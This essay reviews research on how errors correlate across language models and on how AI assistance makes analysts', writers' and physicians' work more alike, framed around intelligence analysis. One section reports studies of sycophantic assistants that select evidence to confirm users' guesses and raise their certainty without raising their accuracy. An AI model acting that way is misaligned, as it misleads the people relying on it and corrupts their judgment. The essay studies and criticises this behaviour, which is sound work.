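*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) correlates squared errors instead. That correlation is correctly zero in the table above, but it can still be misleadingly high if everyone gives low probabilities to rare events, because everyone then does badly on the few that happen. Across four Claude models and two older Qwen2.5 models, the average correlation was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later ones. It rose from 0.53 to 0.75 for pairs of Claude models, and from 0.32 to 0.53 for pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model. The paper's explanation is that models fall back on similar base rates when they know nothing about an event. Analysts mostly ask about events that haven't happened yet, so tests on old questions probably understate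 how alike the models' answers will be.

### Hard questions and shared misconceptions

Models can also err together because a question is hard. Suppose one question in ten is so misleading that any model gets it wrong 90% of the time, while each model misses only 2% of the others. Each model is then wrong about 11% of the time. If their errors were independent, three models would all be wrong on 0.13% of questions, but here they are all wrong on 7.3%. A fourth model would be misled by the same questions, and perhaps a human analyst would too, so buying a different model helps only with misconceptions it doesn't share.

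*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) separated the two causes using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions about what hints meant. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. When they had some evidence of a player's convention, GPT-5.4-mini misjudged 32% of players and the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 11%. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%.

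The researchers then fitted an item-response model, a statistical tool from educational testing, which gave each player a difficulty and each language model an ability, and assumed that errors were otherwise independent. Difficulty accounted for most of the joint errors, and for all of them with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. But three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong 1.66 times as often as difficulty alone would explain. This excess disappeared in teams of different models. Teams drawn from four Claude models were all wrong about 7.5% of the players with evidence, compared with 9% for copies of Opus, although their members were individually less accurate. Mixing models therefore removed the joint errors peculiar to one model, but not those caused by difficult players.

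When a player had received no hint, the models mostly answered "A", the convention listed first. Opus 5.5 did so 89% of the time. The models agreed this often because they had no evidence, so an official would have been wrong to read their agreement as confidence.

People also tend to be wrong on the same questions. Beaumaster and Schrater examined the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. If errors were independent among the most accurate tenth of its forecasters, three people would all be wrong on 0.15% of questions, but the real figure was 2.95%. The expected rate for the copies of Opus 5.5 was also 0.15% under independence, but they were all wrong 9% of the time. The tasks are too different to make much of the gap between 2.95% and 9%, but a comparison that assumes people's errors are independent is clearly unfair to the models.

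Multiple-choice questions reveal misconceptions better, because if a question is merely hard, models' errors should be spread across the wrong options. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking wrong options at random would match a third of the time.

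A majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). The models averaged about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not have known which one.

Some of this similarity may be due more to the questions than to the models. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, and Colombian law students might well choose the same ones. A few of the hardest questions were unfair. Two relied on a document the models had not seen, and one had the option "thirty percent (10%)".

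*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with models from 2025 and earlier. It used answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Among 71 models on the other, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

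That last result is bad news for an agency that wants several good models, but mistakes in the answer key could explain part of it. If the key is wrong, the best models will tend to give the correct answer, and they will all count as making the same error.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants to interview. With twenty employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the choices had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But if agencies use models to choose which tips to follow up, every agency could pass over the same good tip.

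### Results for models from 2026

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better. An error here means choosing the wrong answer, so the errors of two judges who flipped coins would be uncorrelated. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers. The small models are mostly from 2024, and the frontier models include three versions of Gemini.

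| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three versions of Gemini (six frontier models) | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three strong models from three companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, which is their effective number. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as different versions of Gemini (0.40), so changing supplier did not increase independence on this task. Adding the five small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number and made the majority slightly more accurate. However, the three strong models alone were more accurate than either of these panels, despite having the lowest effective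 number in the table. An agency that chose its panel to maximise the effective number would therefore not have chosen the most accurate one.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier models barely changed (0.465 before, 0.467 after). This seems to point to shared misconceptions, but the adjustment may not have removed all the shared difficulty. They measured difficulty by how often the small models failed, and strong models may fail on different cases.

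An average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.46 among fifteen leading models. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all fifteen would be wrong together on about 0.1% of questions, but they were all wrong on 16 of 480, or 3.3%. These shared failures matter more than the average to an office that warns of attacks, because consulting a second or third model doesn't help on those questions.

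There is little evidence yet on the models of late 2026. In *VRLLM* (2026), several models scored the same 10,000 financial transactions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7 and the older Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the transactions similarly, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.86. Gemini 4 Argon's average correlation with the others was only 0.26. These correlations compare the models' answers rather than their errors, and accurate models should agree to some extent. Gemini's scores may contain information that the others missed, or they may be worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all new models are interchangeable.

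*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests more directly whether models agree only because they are correct. Seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios, and the analysis removed the part of each decision that followed from an asset's true value. The remaining parts were still correlated across models, and the correlation was stronger for more capable models.

### Open-ended answers

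An analyst who asks for possible explanations of a military build-up is asking an open-ended question that may have no answer key. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests of this kind, such as brainstorming and writing, with more than 70 models. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then scored the similarity of each pair of answers, where 1 means practically the same.

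When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page.

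These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar varied answers would score. As a reference, Jiang and colleagues give random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but these answer unrelated requests and so naturally score low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains beyond this baseline. Neither paper measured how similar people's answers would be.

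Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time metaphor test with fifteen newer models and counted the images in the answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Other images included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, though many of these came from a few models that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

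If models' explanations of a build-up follow the same pattern as their metaphors, most analysts who accept a model's first answer will get the same common explanation, whichever model they use. They can often still get less common explanations by asking for them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and changing a prompt costs an agency much less than adding a second model.

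In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers in 25 legal situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave a reasonable number and the rest an ideal one, and only the first group was compared with the models. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the questions, and the models' answers were usually more tightly clustered. Nearly all the models said 24 hours on the landlord question. The researchers had told the models to give a number without reasoning, which may have encouraged stock answers.

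Models sometimes varied in their answers without covering the human range. When asked how long the government could detain an immigrant before deportation, the models disagreed with one another more than people did, but their median answer was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. An agency that checked only for disagreement among its models would have missed that nearly all of them leaned the same way.

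### Models that deliberate

Joaquin Navajas ran the Buenos Aires experiment in which small groups of people talked before researchers averaged their answers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) later tried the procedure on three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models estimated the number of discs in a jar, reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work and forecast World Cup football results. Each model first answered alone, and then groups of three exchanged short messages until they agreed.

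In all four tasks, groups of different models agreed on answers that were more accurate than the average of their members' first answers. The researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model in two of the tasks, and those groups did not measurably gain from discussion in either. This is the best evidence against the idea that the three models are a single oracle with noise, because if they differed only by noise, mixed groups should have gained no more than groups of copies.

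In three of the four tasks, the best single model's own answers were still more accurate than the mixed group's. But the best model varied by task. Google's was best with the discs and the football, and Anthropic's with the papers. An agency that has tested its models on the kind of question it asks could use the most accurate one, while an agency that hasn't would be safer with a mixed group. The researchers don't know whether larger models would benefit as much.

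Deliberation also hides the models' initial disagreement, which is what made deliberating useful. In the sabotage task, the models gave private ratings after their discussion, and 417 of 447 exactly matched the group's answer. An agency using this method should keep the models' first answers, since the later ones would show analysts almost complete agreement.

### Choosing a panel by behaviour

Company names are a poor guide to which models differ, so researchers have tried to choose panels of models by observing the models themselves. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues gave 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics and planning. They grouped the models by the similarity of their written reasoning and took the most typical model from each of three groups. They then tested these three on 200 forecasting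 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended.

The trio narrowly beat a vote of all 25 models. On one set of 100 questions, it was right 81 times and the full vote 80 times. On the other set, it scored 0.302 against 0.296. About one in eight randomly chosen trios did as well, and another way of grouping the models gave a worse result on one set and a better result on the other. The main benefit was that a panel of three needs 88% fewer model calls. Choosing models that were as different as possible from others in their group did not help. On one set, such a panel did worse than about 95% of random panels of the same size.

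*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) examines the forecasting errors of fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A simple statistical method for weighting the models' forecasts was fitted on 160 older questions. On 94 newer questions, the weighted forecasts had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average (lower is better). The method tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unusual than to models that were accurate.

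This is weaker evidence for choosing models by the independence of their errors than it appears. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the plain average was worse than no forecast, and the learned weights were barely better. Part of the gain may have come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%. With only fifteen models, the link between weight and independence could also be due to chance.

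Douven's results show why an agency should choose its panel using recent questions. On the full set of 208 questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the large commercial ones. On questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the gap was only 9%, apparently because the large models had memorized some of the answers to the older questions.

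### Giving each model different evidence

Another option is to give the models different information. Beaumaster and Schrater found that human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who had the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. These results suggest that shared information matters more than a shared method, although similar people may have joined the same teams. The finding may not apply to copies of a model, which have far more in common than people who took the same course.

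Dividing the reports among copies of the same model may not reduce error. Suppose a model that reads every report has an error variance of 1, half from gaps in the evidence and half from its own way of reading. If three copies each read a different third of the reports, the variance from the evidence triples to 1.5 for each copy, and averaging their answers reduces it to 0.5. The error from the model's way of reading is the same in every copy, so averaging leaves that variance at 0.5. The total is 1, the same as for one copy that reads everything. In practice the result could easily be worse. Reports of a fuel depot and a blood drive mean more together than apart, and if each copy knows about only one of them, the agency has created a hidden profile.

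Leaving out one important source at a time would be more useful. The agency could give one copy of the model all the reports on country X and another copy everything except those from the source close to the cabinet. If the first copy estimates a 25% chance of an attack and the second estimates 60%, the lower estimate depends on one person, who may be mistaken or lying. Analysts could then focus on checking that source. The agency would not need a second model for this test.

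## Experiments on people who consult a language model

Models that give similar answers make analysts more alike only if the analysts adopt what they read. Researchers test whether people do this by giving a model to some participants and not to others, then comparing their work. The work can converge in wording, ideas or conclusions. For example, twenty analysts writing about country X might all call the build-up "coercive signalling", consider the same four explanations, or conclude that an attack is unlikely.

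Shared wording does an agency little harm, since editors impose a house style anyway. The other two kinds of similarity bear directly on judgment. Many studies measure similarity with embeddings, which reflect both wording and ideas, so a rise in similarity can be hard to interpret.

### Stories and business ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. They randomly chose about a third to write alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Most people who could ask for ideas did.

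Readers who did not know about the experiment rated the stories. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories by people writing alone. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. These shifts were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories people wrote alone. The measure doesn't separate similar ideas from similar wording, and stories, unlike analysts' reports, have no conclusions to compare.

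Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026; first circulated in 2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 management consultants. On work that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better solutions. Their ideas for a shoe company were better but less varied, according to VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4*. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) put the loss of variety at 41%. On a problem the researchers had picked because it was beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution. That result concerns conclusions rather than ideas, but a drop in average accuracy can't show whether the consultants all made the same mistake.

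Later work mostly confirms the loss of variety in ideas. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that variety fell by about 0.86 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33) when people worked with a model. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which people brainstormed toys, and only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with all of the human ones.

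The loss isn't inevitable, though. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reran the story experiment with deliberately varied AI ideas, and the stories did not become significantly more alike. With only 97 stories, the null result alone is weak evidence, but the estimates were slightly negative (−0.49 and −0.36, with standard errors of about 0.5), which is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as Doshi and Hauser's. The original stories were therefore probably alike because the AI's suggestions were similar, and a model can give more varied suggestions.

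People can also undo some of the convergence. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), writers who went back and forth with a model gradually moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much but not all of the lost variety. An analyst with an hour to write would have less chance to do this than one with a week.

### Essays and answers that change position

To study conclusions, researchers need a task in which people take sides. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 let the model write less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The remaining 27 were heavy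 users. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written without a model had been neutral (an invented figure), about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. In the country X example, the equivalent would be most analysts drifting towards "roughly even chance". The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people without a model were with theirs.

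The heavy users chose how much to use the model, so this comparison is not randomised. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more likely to hand the essay to a model and also more likely to write a neutral essay without one. A randomised comparison would compare all 55 people who had the model with the 45 who didn't. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without a model, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%, or from 40% to 54% in the invented example. In groups this small, that could easily be chance. If the light users were the more opinionated half, the increase would be smaller and might disappear. An essay's stance can also differ from its writer's belief, but that is only partly reassuring for an agency, because policymakers read the text.

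The second experiment avoids self-selection by having people and models revise the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

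The researchers used embeddings to map how each revision moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved a short way in many directions, while the models' moved further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. This happened with all three models and, to a lesser extent, even when they were told to make minimal edits. Part of the shift was certainly wording, since the models cut personal pronouns by roughly half and added adjectives.

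Some of the edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion. In an intelligence draft, the first edit would remove the hedge from a judgment, and the second would give a reason that contradicts the judgment. Abdulhai and colleagues say conclusions changed frequently and give examples, so the effect on conclusions is less precisely established than the effect on wording. A real writer could also have noticed these edits and rejected them.

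In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a larger scale. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays under three prompts. The essays lost 70% to 78% of their variance in cohesion, meaning how their parts were linked. But they varied more in how many perspectives they covered, and a more specific prompt made the depth of argument more varied instead of less. Again, no students took part in the revising, and a related model, GPT-5, scored the results. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an office's diversity by how similar its reports look.

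Models can also push people towards a definite answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice made participants less willing to suspend judgment and more confident, while their accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced the increase in confidence by about a quarter but did not prevent the loss of accuracy. Both this result and the neutral essays are consistent with people moving towards the model's position, since a model tends to be even-handed when asked for an essay but to give an answer when asked a question. Agencies need people who can say "I don't know", as the State Department's analysts did in 2002 about when Iraq might get a nuclear weapon.

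### Forecasters with a good and a bad assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to intelligence work. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that would not make forecasts, so the experiment compares strong assistance with weak assistance rather than with no assistance.

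The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. The group figures come from medians.

| | Individual error | Group error | Individual error without Bitcoin | Group error without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful assistant | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Both assistants made individuals more accurate, by 24% and 28%, and helped weaker and stronger forecasters about equally. The pooled result depends almost entirely on one question, about the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The biased assistant happened to push its users towards much larger numbers, which were closer to the truth.

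Without that question, the biased assistant still cut individual error by about 29% but nearly doubled the group's error. The variance formula predicts this pattern when an assistant replaces private errors with a shared one. The careful assistant reduced both. I find this the most interesting result in the paper, but it is fragile. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question after seeing the data, and only five others remain. Their description also leaves some doubt about whether they took the median of the forecasts or of the errors, and only the first is a pooled forecast. They say they remain largely agnostic about the effect on pooled accuracy.

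The evidence on the range of forecasts is indirect. On all six questions, individual errors varied less among people using either assistant than in the control group, by an average of 28% with the careful assistant and 39% with the biased one. But a forecast that is ten too high has the same error as one that is ten too low, so a narrower range of errors doesn't prove that the forecasts were more alike.

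Much of the narrowing probably came from eliminating wild guesses. The biased assistant overstated the number of commercial flights in operation by 46% when asked for it directly. Yet its users' average error was only 0.03 of the control group's standard deviation, which suggests that some people in the control group were wrong by orders of magnitude. A career analyst rarely makes such mistakes about her own subject, so she has less to gain from the assistant, and when she differs from her colleagues, she is more likely to have a reason.

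### Physicians

Physicians resemble analysts more closely, since they are trained experts who judge from incomplete evidence. Reports of trials with physicians tend to focus on average performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of these trials. In one randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, it improved their treatment decisions, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This suggests that analysts could still benefit from an assistant if their agency had them commit to a view before opening it.

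*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) allows a rough estimate of whether physicians' remaining mistakes become more alike when they consult a model, which average accuracy can't show. The study's 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a model. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% if it had one.

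At those rates, if twenty doctors with the right diagnosis all read the same wrong advice, one or two would switch to it if it came without a citation, and thirteen would switch if it came with one. In the second case, a meeting held afterwards would find a clear majority for the wrong answer. The advice with citations may also have been more persuasive in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. But intelligence agencies will surely want assistants that cite reports, and a citation shows that a report exists but not that it supports the judgment.

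*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) indicates how much variety people could lose by adopting models' judgments. Physicians and models rated which preventive measures to offer two patients. The physicians' ratings had typical standard deviations of 0.77 and 0.86 in long visits, and 1.39 and 1.33 in short visits. The models' standard deviations stayed between 0.40 and 0.55 throughout. No physician used a model in this study. If physicians adopted the models' ratings, they would lose the most variety when time was short, and analysts writing to a deadline might too.

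Some of that lost variety would be error. In *PsychBench* (2025), a model helped junior psychiatrists with prescribing but made a negligible difference to experienced ones. Juniors who catch up with their seniors become more like them, and patients benefit. An agency has a reason to be more careful, because a junior analyst sometimes sees what her seniors have missed, as the Israeli sergeant did in 2023. There seem to be no comparable published measurements of variation among lawyers or security specialists who use a model.

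### Assistants that agree with everyone

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains that a sycophantic assistant chooses evidence that would be typical if the user's stated hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes it for a fair sample. A neutral assistant would choose evidence that reflects the world. Because a sycophantic assistant fits its evidence to each user's hypothesis, it gives people no common answer to converge on.

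Suppose all twenty analysts think there is an 80% chance that X is bluffing and a 20% chance that it will attack. Each names one explanation to the assistant, choosing it with the probability she gives it, so about sixteen say "bluff" and four say "attack". The assistant then shows each analyst one report. The report favours a bluff 75% of the time if she said "bluff", and 25% of the time if she said "attack". By Bayes' theorem, an analyst who thinks the assistant picked the report fairly raises her estimate of a bluff to 92.3% if the report favours a bluff, and lowers it to 57.1% if the report favours an attack. Reports favour a bluff 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), so the average estimate stays at 80% (0.65 × 92.3% + 0.35 × 57.1%).

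This holds for any number of hypotheses. Let p(h) be the analyst's belief in hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the chance of seeing evidence d if h is true. Her average belief in h after one exchange is

Σ_d [p(d|h) p(h) / Σ_k p(d|k) p(k)] × Σ_k p(d|k) p(k) = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The fraction is Bayes' theorem. The sum that multiplies it is the chance that the assistant shows d, averaged over the hypotheses she might name. This sum equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel.

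Each analyst nevertheless becomes more certain with repetition. After many exchanges, about sixteen are certain of a bluff and four are certain of an attack. The average is still 80%, so the pooled forecast is no worse. But if 80% was the right probability, an individual analyst's expected Brier score has doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32. The office still has four sincere dissenters, but they know nothing about X that the others don't, because the assistant has only repeated each analyst's first guess to her.

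Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people's first guess is too narrow, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, they saw a new sequence that obeyed the rule.

| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
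|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary assistant did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm. A fifth version praised users enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences. Its users did no worse than those with the ordinary assistant, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the harm comes from the choice of evidence, and that an agency could remove all the flattery from an assistant's tone without fixing the problem.

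Contradicting people also helped less than showing them a random sample. An assistant that attacks an analyst's view still selects evidence based on that view. The analyst might learn more by asking for every comparable build-up of the past thirty years and how each one ended. The puzzle took about five minutes and the participants didn't care about the answer, so these effects may differ in size for a question like the one about X.

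Other experiments have examined opinions people do care about. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that such a model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. In both studies, people thought better of the model that agreed with them.

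That preference is a problem for anyone choosing an assistant by user ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They rated the unmodified assistant about the same as the sycophantic ones. The differences among the assistants in how often they lowered people's confidence fell just short of statistical significance.

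An adviser's agreement doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants thought more sycophantic advisers were less manipulative, but they made similar donations whether they had advice from a model, a person or nobody. Perhaps people deciding what to donate are already surer of their views than people trying to work out a fact.

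Sycophancy can also spoil a second opinion from a model that would have answered well on its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 medical cases, first without a clinician's view and then with either an expert's view or a misleading one. The clinician's input could move the models toward accurate recommendations or harmful ones. An analyst who wants an independent second opinion therefore has to ask for it before she gives her own.

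## Observations of AI use in working institutions

People in a working institution decide for themselves whether to use a model, often without telling anyone, whereas in an experiment researchers decide for them. A change in their work may therefore have a cause other than the model. But they care about the result, and they have months to get used to the tool.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

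After measuring how strongly the errors of three companies' models correlate, Spiro looked for signs that people had begun to follow the models. He used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

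The community forecasts tended to move towards the forecasts the models later gave (a correlation of 0.20). On its own, this is little evidence that the models influenced the crowd, because new information can bring both forecasts closer to the truth independently. For example, the crowd might give a ceasefire a 30% chance in October, then raise its forecast as people read about winter events that make one more likely. A model asked in 2025 would also give a high figure because its training text covers that winter.

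Spiro therefore fitted a regression that separates the two kinds of movement:

shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

Here β₁ is the share of the distance to the truth that the crowd covered, and β₂ is the additional share of the distance to the models' forecast that it covered. The estimates were −0.015 for β₀, 0.061 for β₁ and 0.023 for β₂. If the crowd started at 30%, the models said 60% and the ceasefire happened, the expected shift would be −1.5 + 0.061 × 70 + 0.023 × 30, or about 3.5 percentage points, of which the models would account for only 0.7. The standard error of β₂ was 0.025, so the true value could easily be zero.

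The study had little chance of detecting an effect this small. If β₂ really were 0.023, the study's power, or its chance of finding a statistically significant effect, would be only 23%. By the standard calculation, reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that about 500 would be enough, but by the same calculation, 500 would raise the power only to about 46%.

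The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the Metaculus crowd may have moved up to about 7% of the way to the models' forecasts by February 2023. This still rules out a shift as large as the one in the invented example, where twenty analysts ask a model first and each moves 80% of the way.

An influence from ChatGPT would have been surprising, because it had been public for only two months. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than even the later models in the regression, so they had reason to ignore a chatbot. If only a few of them had copied one, the median would barely have moved. The models in the regression date from 2024, so nobody could have consulted them at the time. If the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave different forecasts, the regression would tend to understate its influence.

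Spiro also finds no sign of a collapse in variety, because the variance of the community forecasts did not change. But that variance measures how the community forecasts differ from question to question. If everyone forecasting the ceasefire had switched to the old median, it would have stayed the same. Detecting convergence would require the spread of individual forecasts on each question.

In his third study, he examines whether people's errors came to follow the same pattern as the models'. The table shows by how many percentage points each overestimated the chance of events. Minus signs mark underestimates.

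| Topic | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

Across the five topics, the models' errors correlated at 0.87 with the errors people made before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with those they made afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited people's existing biases and that people did not become more like the models.

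Five topics are too few to support much of this. Most of the reversal comes from technology. Without it, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.41, which is hardly a change. Only eight technology questions fall in the later period, and if one of them had resolved the other way, the topic's average error would have moved by 12.5 points. By Spiro's own test, the drop in correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The models' column also seems to combine questions from both periods, about three-quarters of them from before ChatGPT. If so, the models and the earlier forecasters were mostly scored against the same outcomes, which by itself makes their errors look alike.

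Models plausibly inherit human biases, since they learn from what people write. Spiro warns that if an analyst with a common misconception asks a model that learned the same misconception, she gets what looks like independent confirmation, whereas a colleague might have argued her out of it.

### Peer reviews at ICLR 2026

Academic peer review is closer to an agency's work than public forecasting is, because several experts read the same paper and write separate judgments, which a more senior person reads before deciding. Models generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, according to a 2025 analysis by Emi.

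Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the strengths and weaknesses listed in the AI reviews with those listed in reviews written by people. The AI reviews focused less on whether a paper was clear, relevant and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work, scale it up and put it to practical use. Their scores were a full point higher on average.

If each paper had four reviews and the AI reviews were distributed at random, about 39% of papers would have had no AI reviews and about 20% would have had two or more. If two favourable AI reviews praised the same things, a chair might mistake them for agreement between two experts, as an official might with similar drafts from two agencies.

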